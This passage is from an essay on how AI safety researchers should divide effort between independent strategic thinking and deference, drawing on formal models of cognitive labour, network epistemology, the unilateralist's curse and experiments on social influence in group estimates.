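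In the comments, Benson-Tilsen compares the task to getting to the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most current alignment research is like drawing nicer sketches of the moon as seen with the naked eye. Some interpretability work is like grinding stone, which might eventually lead to telescopes and then to other lenses useful for a moon mission. Most theoretical work on agents is like mathematicians doing math for fun, which produces calculus and helps a great deal, but only after a very long time. Benson-Tilsen thinks some other line of work would get there much sooner, but doesn't know what it is or know of anyone who does.

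If the analogy is right, un-deferring may be necessary for the core problems but is far from enough. Benson-Tilsen spent about a decade on them, mentored others with "unknown success", and presents the advice as strongly worded opinion without evidence. The advice applies only to people working on the design of minds, and leaves out governance, recruiting and everything social. Benson-Tilsen doesn't especially recommend that anyone take up these problems, and thinks stopping AGI capabilities research is more important.

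Benson-Tilsen also sees value in some of the work on easier problems. Some of it makes the dangers clearer to other people, and at the current margin the best work of that kind may be significantly more important than alignment research proper, because it could help slow down capabilities research. A technical contributor could do such work well without having questioned the foundations of the field. But Benson-Tilsen objects when people take a job two steps removed from the hard problems and convince themselves that they are solving those problems. Benson-Tilsen thinks it would be healthier for them to say "I don't want to pay that really high price".

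So the argument applies fully only to a small group. It implies that everyone else should be honest about what their work does, which takes some strategic thought, but much less than working on the core problems would.

### How much projects differ

Whether the mathematician should spend time on any of this depends on how far the projects open to her differ in value. Suppose half of them are good and half are poor, and she can't yet tell them apart, so a project taken on trust has a 50% chance of being good. Let a good project be worth *a*, a poor one *b*, and let her spend a fraction *f* of her time on strategy, which raises her chance of choosing a good one to *q*. She comes out ahead if

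(1 − *f*) × (*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*) > (*a* + *b*)/2.

This is the earlier break-even calculation with the quality of the choice made explicit. The table gives the value of *q* at which she breaks even.

| Value of a good and a poor project | Chance of a good project needed if strategy takes 5% of her time | Needed if it takes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 1 | 53.2% | 65.3% |
| 2 and 1 | 57.9% | 87.5% |
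| 1.1 and 1 | impossible | impossible |
| 1 and −0.5 (poor projects do harm) | 50.9% | 54.2% |

If good projects are ten times as valuable as poor ones, a researcher should spend two and a half weeks a year thinking about which to choose if doing so raises her chance of picking a good one by at least about three percentage points. If good projects are only a tenth better, even a perfect choice gains her less than 5% over a random one, and she loses slightly more than that by spending the time, so she would do better to start work right away. When poor projects do harm, almost any improvement in her chances justifies the time, because the average project achieves so little that she loses very little by working on it less.

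Nobody appears to have measured the real spread, and a tenfold difference is only an illustration. Researchers who want everyone to think about strategy tend to assume the spread is large. Gillen tells fellows that their work "kinda only matters" if it makes significant advances, and *Path to Victory* quotes Wentworth's view that a badly chosen subproblem yields nothing. Kidd describes existing directions as continually generating new ones, which suggests a smaller spread, since an ordinary project may lead to a better one.

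Even when projects differ greatly in value, strategic thinking helps the mathematician only if she can tell good projects from poor ones, and the immaturity that makes projects differ so much also makes them hard to judge. In Benson-Tilsen's moon analogy, the projects differ enormously, but a thoughtful Greek might well have kept sketching, because nothing about grinding stone suggested rockets. If thinking leaves the mathematician's odds of picking the better project at 50%, it wastes her time however much the projects differ. The case for a little strategy is strongest where the differences are both large and visible, for instance where a few questions would show that nobody has any idea how a project could help.

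Her options may also differ much less than those across the field as a whole. If her friend's team offers three problems within one agenda, she can't gain much by comparing them. The larger differences probably lie between agendas or institutions, so an hour of thought helps her more before she joins the team than after.

A commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* thinks that some work done in the name of AI safety is very likely increasing existential risk. The examples are a call to race China to advanced AI, a proposal to sabotage countries that cross some threshold, and Yudkowsky's readiness to have governments bomb data centres. This is one person's opinion, and all three examples are strategies from people who had thought a good deal about strategy. They show that strategic thinking can go badly wrong, but give little evidence that technical projects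 do harm. A technical project could still do harm in a fairly simple way, for example if a method for controlling models mainly helped a lab release more dangerous ones sooner. A contributor can consider that risk without first ranking every agenda in the field.

### What a researcher might have to be able to do

"Examine the big picture" could mean an afternoon's work or several years'. The post on confusion proposes some specific tests. Its author had talked with about 75 fellows and suspected that many of them couldn't pass any of the tests.

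The easiest task is to explain one threat model to a smart person outside the field by describing a mechanism rather than appealing to Yudkowsky. The author thinks anyone should manage this by the end of a fellowship. LessWrong's *Threat Models (AI)* gives the researcher Rohin Shah's definition, in which a threat model ideally combines a development model, which describes how people get to AGI, with a risk model, which describes how AGI then leads to existential catastrophe. The explanation should ideally cover both, but many popular ones give only the risk model.

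This standard is not hard to meet. The commenter who expects humans to end up as pets at best set out a threat model in a few hundred words and reports that people usually follow it if they have a rough grasp of evolutionary biology or the history of colonialism. But the threat model doesn't help much with choosing research. The commenter's main advice is to avoid building superintelligence or, failing that, to build the kindest possible owner. That would not help the mathematician judge whether her friend's project is any good.

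Writing her own threat model from a blank page, without references, is harder for a fellow. She will get stuck, and according to the post, the places where she gets stuck are the most valuable result, because they show which assumptions she has been taking from other people. Shlegeris's exercise of locating the "sorrys" has the same purpose. She might also discover a problem more basic than a missing step. One commenter suggests that someone who can't say why superintelligence threatens humanity should perhaps say that they don't know whether it does. The writing takes a day or two, but she can spend as long as she likes investigating the gaps.

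Or she could learn to predict how a senior researcher would answer a new question, and why. The post suggests picking someone who has published a lot, such as Paul Christiano or Joe Carlsmith, and reading them closely for about five hours a week, or 40 to 60 hours over a fellowship. It presents this as a complement to an inside view, because she can understand Carlsmith's model thoroughly without believing it. She can test her understanding by writing down her prediction and then looking up the real answer or asking for it, although this won't tell her whether Carlsmith is right. Answers to strategic questions usually can't be checked this way.

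Gillen's standard, unlike these tests, requires a researcher to know how her own project would help, which was the worry behind the comparison with chemistry. He wants researchers to understand every step in the motivation for their work, from today's experiment up to a superintelligence that people understand well enough to know it will act as they intended. That understanding includes how the system stores its goals and why those goals would stay the same as it learns more about the world. He accepts that most work will be several steps removed from this aim and solve only a small subproblem, provided that researchers know the connection and explain it to others. Even an introduction to the material takes a while. Iliad's *Announcing: Iliad Intensive + Iliad Fellowship* describes a month-long taught course as a broad introduction to technical alignment, and a researcher would spend that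 month before examining anything for herself.

### Learning by doing the research

The usual reply to all these tests is that understanding comes from research, so a newcomer should start on a project and let her view of the whole develop. The post on confusion partly agrees, on the grounds that many researchers get their best intuitions from running experiments and hitting dead ends, and that a fellowship that presses people for results is probably better than one that produces "30 deeply confused people and zero papers". *Even more early career EAs should try AI safety technical* likewise recommends some first steps in alignment research as a way to begin an inside view, and expects this to help even people who later move into policy, because they will be better at telling useful safety research from "fake-useful" research. Wentworth, who wants people on the hard problems, reportedly thinks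 they have about five years of bad ideas to get through before they produce possibly good ones, which is an argument for starting soon.

Working on a problem may also teach a researcher to recognise bad answers to it, a skill that becomes more valuable as AI systems do more of the work. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two views of research done now. In the additive model, it is a small contribution beside what AI will later produce. In the multiplicative model, what people learn now makes them better at directing AI and judging its output, much as a supervisor directs a graduate student, and each unit of experience might be worth ten times as much later.

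But that is judgement about one problem. A stone grinder could become the best in Greece without learning whether lenses are the way to the moon. Nanda allows that research skills may build some intuitions that help with strategy, but part of the benefit of research experience seems to come from spending time with people who discuss the problem. A researcher who only works inside one agenda will learn its practical difficulties well but may never hear a good argument against its purpose.

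So doing research can teach a researcher much of what she needs to understand the big picture, but it probably won't prompt her to stop and think about it. The mathematician could join the team, write her blank page after a month or two, when she knows enough to get stuck on interesting questions, and return to it before she renews her contract. This would take a few days away from her research. If she waited five years, she would know more, but by then her reputation and income might depend on the agenda.

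A technical contributor could explain a threat model, write one down or predict Carlsmith's answers without becoming a strategist, because these tasks would take up only part of her first year and wouldn't direct anyone else's work. Gillen's full chain is a borderline case. A researcher who checks it once for her own project is still a contributor. But if she has to keep reviewing every link as the field changes, and be ready to switch whenever one fails, she will spend as much time on it as a strategist would, even if nobody follows her conclusions. Leong asks for "extremely well developed strategic understanding" only from the few people who decide which gaps the field should fill, while Gillen asks for something close to it from every fellow on the programme.

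## Models of divided research effort and shared error

If every fellow on a programme followed Gillen's advice perfectly, they would all reason without mistakes about the whole path to a solution. Given the same evidence, they might all conclude that the same agenda was the most promising and join it, leaving nobody working on the next-best idea if the favourite failed. Philosophers of science have built formal models of this problem since about 1990. The models simplify a great deal and are not about AI, but they help show when a field gains from having people who think for themselves or people who go where they are sent.

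### Twenty researchers and two agendas

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, introduces the problem with a story about chemistry. In 1774 almost every chemist in Europe favoured the theory that burning releases a substance called phlogiston, but by 1804 they had abandoned it. Kitcher imagines that the chemists were all perfectly rational, and that a single experiment in 1787 shifted the evidence from 51–49 in favour of phlogiston to 51–49 against. They would all have changed sides as soon as they heard the result. A "philosopher-monarch" in charge of the chemists would prefer to have some of them working on each theory, because the evidence was so close.

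Kitcher models the chance that a method succeeds when *n* people work on it as *p* × (1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the chance of success with unlimited labour and *k* measures how quickly the chance approaches *p* as people are added. Each new person raises the chance of success by less than the one before.

Suppose twenty AI safety researchers must choose between agendas A and B. With *n* people, A succeeds with probability 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^*n*) and B with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.8^*n*), which is Kitcher's function with *k* at about 0.22. On one reading, A has a 50% chance of being sound, B has a 30% chance, and each researcher on a sound agenda has a one in five chance of finding the solution. The two agendas succeed or fail independently, and one success is enough.

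If all twenty work on A, the chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^20), or about 0.49. If twelve work on A and eight on B, A succeeds with probability 0.466 and B with probability 0.250. Both fail with probability 0.534 × 0.750, or 0.40, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.60.

| People on A | People on B | Chance that at least one agenda succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 49.4% |
| 19 | 1 | 52.3% |
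| 16 | 4 | 57.7% |
| 12 | 8 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 10 | 59.5% |
| 5 | 15 | 52.8% |
| 0 | 20 | 29.7% |

The twentieth person on A adds about 0.14 percentage points, but would add about three points as the first person on B, even though B is the worse agenda. The exact split hardly matters, since ten and ten is almost as good as twelve and eight.

Twenty strategists who share the same evidence, and who each ask which agenda is more promising, will all choose A and get 49%. Twenty people who defer to one good allocator can get 60% if she sends eight of them to B. Those eight don't have to believe that B is better, because they can defer to her on which problem to work on without deferring on what to believe. Kitcher similarly distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and argues that working on an idea one thinks inferior starts to look rational only when one considers what everybody else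 is doing.

The allocator can see where everyone is working, but she knows no more than the others about the merits of A and B. A researcher who could also see where everyone was working wouldn't need her. They could ask where one more person would help most, which takes much less strategic skill than judging the whole field. But if all twenty researchers asked at once, they would all see that nobody was on B and move there, so they would have to choose in turn or talk to each other.

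Real strategists also disagree, and this can spread them out without an allocator. If each of the twenty independently had a 60% chance of favouring A, about twelve would join A and eight would join B. Kitcher's monarch would likewise have preferred some of the chemists to be less clear-headed. Disagreement spreads strategists out only if they make their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same few blog posts, they will probably choose the same agenda.

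Spreading people out also protects the field when the allocator is wrong. If she thinks B is the better agenda and sends twelve people there and eight to A, the chance of success is still 58%, compared with 30% if twenty strategists all make the same mistake and join B. But she needs to recognise worthless agendas. If she divides the twenty equally among A, B and three agendas with no chance of success, the overall chance falls to 42%, which is worse than putting everyone on A.

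How much she gains by splitting them also depends on whether the agendas fail for the same reasons. Kitcher simplifies the algebra by assuming that the two methods can't both succeed, which makes the best split here eleven and nine, with a 72% chance of success. At the other extreme, B might be sound only if A is, because both rest on the same assumption about how AI systems will develop. The twelve–eight split then gives 48%, slightly less than keeping everyone on A. Two agendas with different names may therefore offer little protection, and somebody has to understand both well enough to notice that they share an assumption.

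### Prizes, credit and people who move together

AI safety has no philosopher-monarch, and Leong doubts that it would be better off with one. Kitcher shows that ambition can achieve some of what a monarch would. He imagines scientists who care only about winning a prize, which everyone on a successful method has an equal chance of getting. With all twenty researchers on A, each has a 2.5% chance of a prize. Someone who moves to B alone has a 6% chance, so somebody moves. If each successful agenda earns a prize, people stop moving once fourteen are on A and six are on B, where the chance that at least one agenda succeeds is 59%. Twenty selfish researchers therefore do almost as well as they would under the best possible split, and much better than if each picked the agenda most likely to be right.

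In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens extends this to how scientists actually receive credit. Under the priority rule, whoever makes a discovery first gets nearly all the prestige. Strevens argues that this encourages an efficient division of labour. It draws more people to the most promising approach than a scheme that rewards everyone who succeeds, because people on a weaker approach are more likely to come second and get almost nothing. This benefits society when a second discovery of the same thing is worth little.

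Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that this defence assumes findings will replicate, while the rule discourages people from checking whether they do. The objection matters in AI safety because a false report that a method works could lead a lab to release a dangerous system.

A more basic difference is how researchers earn credit. Kitcher's scientists get the prize only if their method succeeds, so a method becomes less attractive as more people work on it. A newcomer to AI safety gets a fellowship, a well-known mentor or a job at a lab long before anyone learns whether the agenda works, and often because the agenda is already popular. If Raymond Douglas is right about the pull of the labs, credit in AI safety may draw people into the same agendas.

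Ambition also fails when an agenda needs several people before it makes progress. Kitcher considers a second kind of function, in which the chance of success rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as more people join. Suppose each agenda follows this curve and reaches its maximum chance of success with eight people, still 50% for A and 30% for B. If twenty researchers work on A and none on B, each has a 2.5% chance of a prize. A researcher who moves to B alone has about a 1.3% chance, so nobody moves. If five move together, each has a 4.1% chance, and the chance that at least one agenda succeeds rises from 50% to 60%.

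Kitcher calls his remedy local autocracy. When the head of a laboratory switches methods, the graduate students switch too, and the community can try something that no individual would have tried alone. This is one of the better formal arguments for technical contributors who defer. If the mathematician and four colleagues are willing to follow their team leader to a neglected agenda, work on it can start. If each of them insisted on being convinced first, the agenda might never grow large enough to show any results.

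The argument depends on having several team leaders who look in different places. If they all watch the same funder, whole groups will crowd together as single researchers did before. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, argues that institutions as well as self-interest help determine how a community divides its effort. In AI safety, those institutions are mainly the fellowships and funders that decide who gets trained and paid.

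### Searching ground nobody has mapped

In Kitcher's model, everyone knows which methods exist and roughly how promising they are. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who have to find this out by moving around a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents one approach to a topic, and its height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat, but it has two hills that scientists can't see from far away.

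Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls ignore everyone else, climb when the ground rises, and occasionally try a new direction. Followers prefer squares that someone has already visited and found valuable. Mavericks avoid squares that anyone has visited. The mavericks did far better than the other two kinds. Four hundred of them explored 90% of the valuable squares within 200 rounds, while 400 followers never got beyond 17%. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share explored to 28%, and Weisberg and Muldoon concluded that mavericks stimulate followers. They also suggested that mavericks cost more, since they can't borrow other people's techniques and equipment, so the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks.

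This result is doubtful support for a field with a few original strategists and many technical contributors, because the code behind it contained mistakes. *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson 2015) reports that the controls stood still 98% of the time on flat ground. It also reports that the followers' rule used "greater than or equal to" where it should have used "greater than", so a follower on flat ground would move back and forth forever between two equally good squares.

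After Alexander and colleagues fixed the code, mavericks no longer helped followers. A hundred followers explored 23% of the valuable squares on their own, and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group's extra progress came entirely from the mavericks' own exploring. Controls, who pay no attention to anyone, now did best. With a hundred scientists and 500 rounds, controls explored 74% of the valuable squares, mavericks 37% and followers 23%.

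Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, thinks the original followers were also implausible because they spent much of their time repeating existing work, which few scientists want to do. Thoma replaced them with "extractors", who do work that resembles earlier successes without duplicating it, and added "explorers", who prefer work unlike anyone else's. A community of explorers generally did best when scientists could move only to a neighbouring square, but mixed communities did best when scientists could see and move at least three squares away, and their advantage grew with the distance.

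Dividing researchers into pioneers and people who build on their work can help, but only if those who build on it know about research outside their own area and can change topic. A technical contributor who joins one agenda and ignores all other work is more like the short-sighted extractors, for whom the division did not help. She can avoid this without becoming a strategist, but she has to read other people's work and be prepared to change topic.

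Alexander and colleagues also tested what happens when scientists copy conclusions from one another. In this model a scientist has up to 96 yes-or-no beliefs, and the value of each one can depend on many of the others. If one scientist finds that changing a belief improves her position, all the others copy the change. When the values were random, copying made almost no difference to the scientists' final positions, and sometimes it hurt. A change that works for one person may not work for someone whose other beliefs differ. When related beliefs tended to support each other, copying helped a lot. In one such case it cut the average search from 989 steps to 215.

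This can easily go wrong when people defer. The mathematician might adopt one strategist's view that the field should invest in basic theory, and another's that AGI is two years away. But the first strategist may favour theory only because she expects to have twenty years, in which case the mathematician would be following a plan that neither strategist would recommend. It would be safer to take both conclusions from the same person, or to ask each strategist what would change their mind. According to Alexander and colleagues, we know very little about which kind of landscape real scientists are searching, so we can't use the model to estimate how common this problem is.

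### How much researchers should hear from each other

Even a community that starts with several options may drop one too early. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied this with a model introduced by two economists. For example, ten doctors can each prescribe an old drug or a new one. The old drug works half the time, and the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor gives, say, 1,000 patients whichever drug she currently thinks is better. She then uses her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with to update her belief by Bayes' rule, and chooses again.

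Suppose the new drug is better but, by chance, produces a run of bad results. If all ten doctors see those results, they may all go back to the old drug. Nobody then collects data on the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If each doctor hears only from two neighbours in a ring, some miss the bad results, keep prescribing the new drug and eventually persuade the others. Zollman found that the less connected community was more likely to reach the right answer, though it took longer. He later suggested that something similar had happened with stomach ulcers, when one influential negative study led nearly everybody to abandon the correct idea that bacteria cause them.

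*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) ran the model with a wider range of numbers and found that the benefit mostly disappeared. Zollman had assumed that the new drug works 50.1% of the time. With ten doctors and a success rate of 51%, the ring was less than two percentage points more reliable, and from 52.5% upwards there was no difference. Group size also mattered. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original 50.1%, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

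The effect therefore appears when the community is small, the data are scarce and the options are hard to tell apart. AI safety strategy fits the last two conditions fairly well. It less clearly fits the first, since more than a thousand people work in the field, though far fewer produce new evidence about strategy. Learning a hundred times more slowly would also be too slow for a field that may have only a few years. Rosenstock and colleagues mention two experiments with human groups that found some evidence of a similar effect, but their own results made them less confident that it matters much in practice.

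They also suggest better remedies than withholding information from researchers. A community can require more data before it gives up on a theory, or include some stubborn members who keep testing an option that looks worse. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that many mechanisms, from slow-changing habits to garbled messages, all help groups by preserving several solutions for a while. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the same mechanisms can do harm by delaying agreement on a correct theory. They also discuss practical ways to promote diversity, such as having funding bodies coordinate research topics.

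In all these models, the community needs somebody to keep working on the unpopular option, whatever her reason. A doctor who prescribes the new drug on her hospital's instructions produces the same data as one who believes in it. But someone who privately disagrees with the consensus and still works on the popular agenda produces no evidence about the alternative, though her opinion might still help when the field decides what to believe.

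### A hundred opinions that may count as three

For that purpose, it matters a lot where people get their opinions. Suppose *n* people each estimate the year in which AGI will arrive. Each person's error has the same variance *s*², a measure of how far off they tend to be, and the errors of any two people have correlation *r*. If *r* is 0, knowing one person's error doesn't help us predict another's. If *r* is 1, they all make the same error.

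To find the variance of the average, we add up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divide by *n*²:

[*n* × *s*² + *n*(*n* − 1) × *r* × *s*²] / *n*² = *s*² × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*.

The average of *m* fully independent opinions would have variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

With 100 people and a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3.3.

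| Correlation between errors | 10 people count as | 100 people count as | 1,000 people count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

As the group grows, the effective number of independent estimates approaches 1/*r*. If each person is typically off by ten years, the average of 100 independent estimates is typically off by one year. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average is typically off by about five and a half years, and adding 900 more people with the same reading habits would barely improve it.

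Nobody seems to have measured *r* for AI safety, and 0.3 is only an example. It can't be estimated from agreement alone. A hundred people may give the same answer because the evidence is good, and then their errors are small, whatever the correlation. The formula describes how much a hundred people can correct each other's mistakes.

In Nanda's story, Bob and Charlie copy Alice's opinion exactly, so *r* is 1 and their three opinions count as one. Benson-Tilsen suspects that something similar is true of the consensus on short timelines.

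But the formula doesn't show that everyone should form their own view. Suppose 100 people defer completely, ten to each of ten strategists whose errors are independent. Together they count as ten independent opinions. A hundred people who think for themselves but whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 count as only 3.3. If people are equally accurate in both groups, the group that defers has the more accurate average.

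Independent strategists may be hard to find, though. If the ten strategists' errors have a correlation of 0.3, they and all their followers together count as only 2.7 independent strategists. Followers also probably wouldn't divide evenly among the ten, and most might copy whoever is best known. A newcomer who wants to reduce the field's shared error should therefore look for evidence the others haven't used, such as work from another discipline or by a critic they haven't read. If she spends six months on the usual reading list, she may reach the same conclusions as the others for the same reasons.

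### When one mistaken person is enough

Averaging makes sense when the group acts on its combined judgement, but sometimes each member can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, 2016) analyses cases in which several well-meaning people could each take a step that affects everyone.

Suppose twenty researchers know of a training method that would help with safety but would help capabilities much more, so that publishing it would do harm. Each of them thinks about it carefully and independently, and has only a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. One person publishing is enough to do the harm, even if the other nineteen judge correctly. The chance that nobody makes the mistake is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so there is a 64% chance that at least one person publishes.

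The group can greatly reduce the risk by requiring several people to agree before anyone acts. If publication needs two people in favour, the chance of a mistake falls to 26%, and if it needs three, the chance is under 8%. If it needs a majority of the twenty, the chance is less than one in a billion, provided their errors are independent.

Independence between people's errors helps when the group pools its opinions, because mistakes cancel out, but it hurts when anyone can act alone, because there are more chances for someone to be wrong. If all twenty people made the same errors, the chance of a harmful publication would be only 5%, though their combined opinion would be no better than one person's.

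This is why the field can want people to think independently and still want them to defer about action. The researcher who favours publishing should say so and give her reasons, because she may have noticed something the others missed. But if the others still disagree, she should usually not publish on her own. One version of the proposal by Bostrom and his co-authors lets a person keep her own judgement while acting as the group would. Cotton-Barratt similarly distinguishes epistemic deference from deference to authority.

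The same arithmetic can also support acting alone. Suppose the step is a good one, such as warning the public about a lab's broken promise, and each of the twenty has only a 5% chance of seeing that it is good. If anyone may act, there is a 64% chance that someone gives the warning, whereas a majority rule would almost certainly prevent it. Deferring to the group is therefore most appropriate when an action is hard to reverse and would do more harm if wrong than good if right. The choice of group also matters, because a lab employee who lets only her colleagues decide whether to tell the public about a danger is leaving the decision to people who have something to lose from disclosure.

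Most technical contributors rarely make decisions of this kind. The mathematician can safely experiment with her choice of problem, but she should be much more careful about publishing something dangerous. She can defer to others on that decision without feeling that she has given up thinking.

### Trusting people whose reasons one can't check

All of this assumes that deferring can be reasonable, which the philosopher John Hardwig defends in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). His main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone because it needed too many kinds of expertise and too many years of work. Each author believed the result partly because they trusted the others. If a person can know something only when she has all the evidence herself, then none of the 99 knew that their result was true, and perhaps nobody did.

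Hardwig thinks a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, as long as she has good reasons to think somebody else has that evidence. Insisting on her own opinion about a question she isn't equipped to judge would make her less rational, since she would be replacing a better-supported belief with a worse-supported one. In later work he adds that the person she trusts has to be honest, competent and careful, and has to know the limits of their own competence.

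AI safety strategists may find the last requirement the hardest to meet, because they get little feedback. Hardwig's argument therefore gives the mathematician more reason to trust a colleague's proof than to trust the same colleague's AI timelines. She may still do better to trust someone else's judgement than her own, which is even less tested.

### Assumptions that fit AI safety badly

In Kitcher's model, scientists know each method's chance of success. He defends this as an idealisation of the rough sense scientists have that too many people are doing the same thing. The example above suggests that rough knowledge can be enough, since the allocator who had A and B the wrong way round still did well. The uncertainty may be greater in AI safety, where some researchers think most current agendas have no chance of solving the core problem. If they are right, dividing people carefully among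 those agendas would be nearly pointless. Benson-Tilsen thinks the right agenda may not exist yet, in which case no allocator could assign anyone to it.

The models also leave out harmful projects. In Kitcher's example, a failed method wastes only labour. Suppose instead that work on B might speed up dangerous AI enough to cancel out any success on either agenda. If the chance of that is above about 17.5%, the twelve–eight split does worse than putting everyone on A. An allocator who cared only about variety would then make things worse by assigning people to B, and the researchers who defer to her would do that work.

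Finally, Kitcher assumes that people can recognise a correct answer when they get one. A chemist can test a proposed structure for a molecule, but an alignment method might appear to work on today's models and fail on a much more capable one, when it is too late to try another. Suppose A and B each produce a convincing method, nobody can tell whether either is sound, and a lab has to choose one. It does best to choose A's, which is sound and properly worked out with probability 0.466 under the twelve–eight split. That probability would be 0.494 if all twenty people worked on A. The eight people on B add nothing unless the lab can combine the methods so that it is safe if either works.

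## Experiments on copying and tests of expert forecasts

The scientists in those simulations copy each other by rules that a programmer chose. Real people might copy too much, or keep an idea that a simulated scientist would drop. Four well-known experiments put people into groups and controlled what they could see of each other's work, and the results at first seem to conflict.

### Copying someone else's guess

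In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions about Switzerland, such as the length of its border with Italy. The students worked in groups of twelve, answered each question five times, and earned more for answers closer to the truth. Between rounds, some saw nothing, some saw the group's average and some saw everybody's guesses. Those who saw other people's guesses moved towards them, which narrowed the range of guesses and left the students more confident, but the groups did not become noticeably more accurate.

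If the mathematician asks a dozen safety researchers when AGI will arrive and they all say three to five years, the narrow range may only show that they have influenced one another. In Lorenz's groups, the true answer tended to end up nearer the edge of the range, so an outsider who used the spread of opinion to measure uncertainty would have been misled.

In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) asked 1,360 people recruited online to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a meal from a photograph. Everyone guessed and then revised twice. In the decentralised groups, everyone had four neighbours and saw their average guess, and the groups' averages moved closer to the truth. In the centralised groups, everybody could see one particular person's guess. The average drifted towards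 that guess, which improved it only if the guess lay in the direction of the truth.

The decentralised groups improved because people whose first guesses were bad revised them more than those whose first guesses were good, so some people evidently had a sense of how well they could judge a jar of sweets. AI strategists probably don't have the same sense about their own views, given Nanda's worry that bad views of the big picture persist because nothing ever refutes them. Other people's confidence may also be a poor guide to whose views to trust. *Accuracy-Risk Trade-Off Due to Social Learning in Crowd-Sourced Financial Predictions* lists earlier findings both for and against social influence, including one that people changed their predictions for the worse after seeing how confident others were.

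AI safety also looks more like the centralised groups, since a few forecasters and bloggers are visible to nearly everybody. Centralisation needn't always be bad. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experimental datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the first guesses are distributed.

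For example, suppose five people guess a quantity whose true value is 100. If they say 40, 50, 60, 70 and 780, their average is 200. If everyone then moves their guess halfway towards that of one prominent member, the average improves if that member said 40, 50, 60 or 70 (with 60, it falls to 130), and gets worse only if the member said 780. But if the five had said 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120, their average would already be right, and following anyone except the person who said 100 would make it less accurate.

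Guesses about when AGI will arrive are often lopsided in the first way, with a tail of very late dates, so a crowd that listens to a prominent forecaster might improve its average. Taking the median could give some of the same protection. In the lopsided group the median is 60, which is much closer to the truth than 200.

*Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes another remedy: look at how individuals respond to other people's answers, and use the answers of those who resist changing their own, because people who know something have a reason not to change. In AI safety, a researcher who has ignored every argument for years would also look resistant, so the method would need some way to tell knowledge from stubbornness.

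### Copying someone else's solution

The other two experiments are closer to research, because the participants had to search for something.

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012), in *Collaborative Learning in Networks*, ran 256 online games in which 16 players had 15 rounds to look for oil on a hidden map. After every round, players saw how much oil they had found, where their three neighbours had drilled and what those wells had yielded. Mason and Watts varied how quickly news could travel through the group. They used a map that should have favoured slow networks, because the best spot was hard to find and the lesser ones were tempting, but the fast networks did better. Players in all the networks beat people who searched alone, because news of a good well soon spread.

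This goes against Zollman's model of doctors, which suggests that a less connected group is more likely to find the better option. Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) got a result closer to Zollman's in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups*. Their participants worked in groups of six to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by combining ingredients, and could use successful combinations as ingredients in later ones. In some groups everybody could learn from everybody else, while in others people could learn from only part of the group at a time. The fully connected groups quickly copied their most successful member and lost most of their variety. The partly connected groups kept several lines of development going, and some of them produced complex remedies that no fully connected group found.

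Much of the difference probably arises because the best solutions in the remedy game combined separate lines of development. A group that abandoned the weaker-looking line early lost half of what it would later need. An oil well, by contrast, is worth the same to whoever copies it, and a player who leaves a poor well for a rich one loses nothing that anybody will need later.

The four tasks also differed in feedback. Players in the oil game learned after each round whether copying had worked, and could go back to exploring if it hadn't. Between rounds, Lorenz's students learned only what other students thought.

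The mathematician's choice of agenda resembles the Swiss questions because she won't know within a month whether interpretability was the right answer, and will have mostly other people's opinions to go on. It also resembles the remedy game if Kidd is right that new directions grow out of old ones, or if a safe AI system will need parts from several agendas. Once she has joined a team, her daily work is more like drilling for oil, because she can see within days whether a colleague's method works on her problem. If it does, she should copy it freely.

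The experiments give some support to organizing the field so that technical contributors share methods widely while separate groups keep separate directions, but it is hard to say how much. The participants were students and people recruited online who spent about an hour on a problem with a known answer, and their careers didn't depend on the result. Nobody has run an experiment of this kind on AI safety researchers. One could ask new fellows to rank research agendas before and after seeing their mentors' rankings. That would show how much the fellows copy, but the experimenter couldn't tell which of them were right.

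### Experts and generalists on the same questions

If the mathematician copies someone else's view of the future, she might choose someone who knows how AI works or someone who is good at forecasting in general. The Forecasting Research Institute has compared the two groups.

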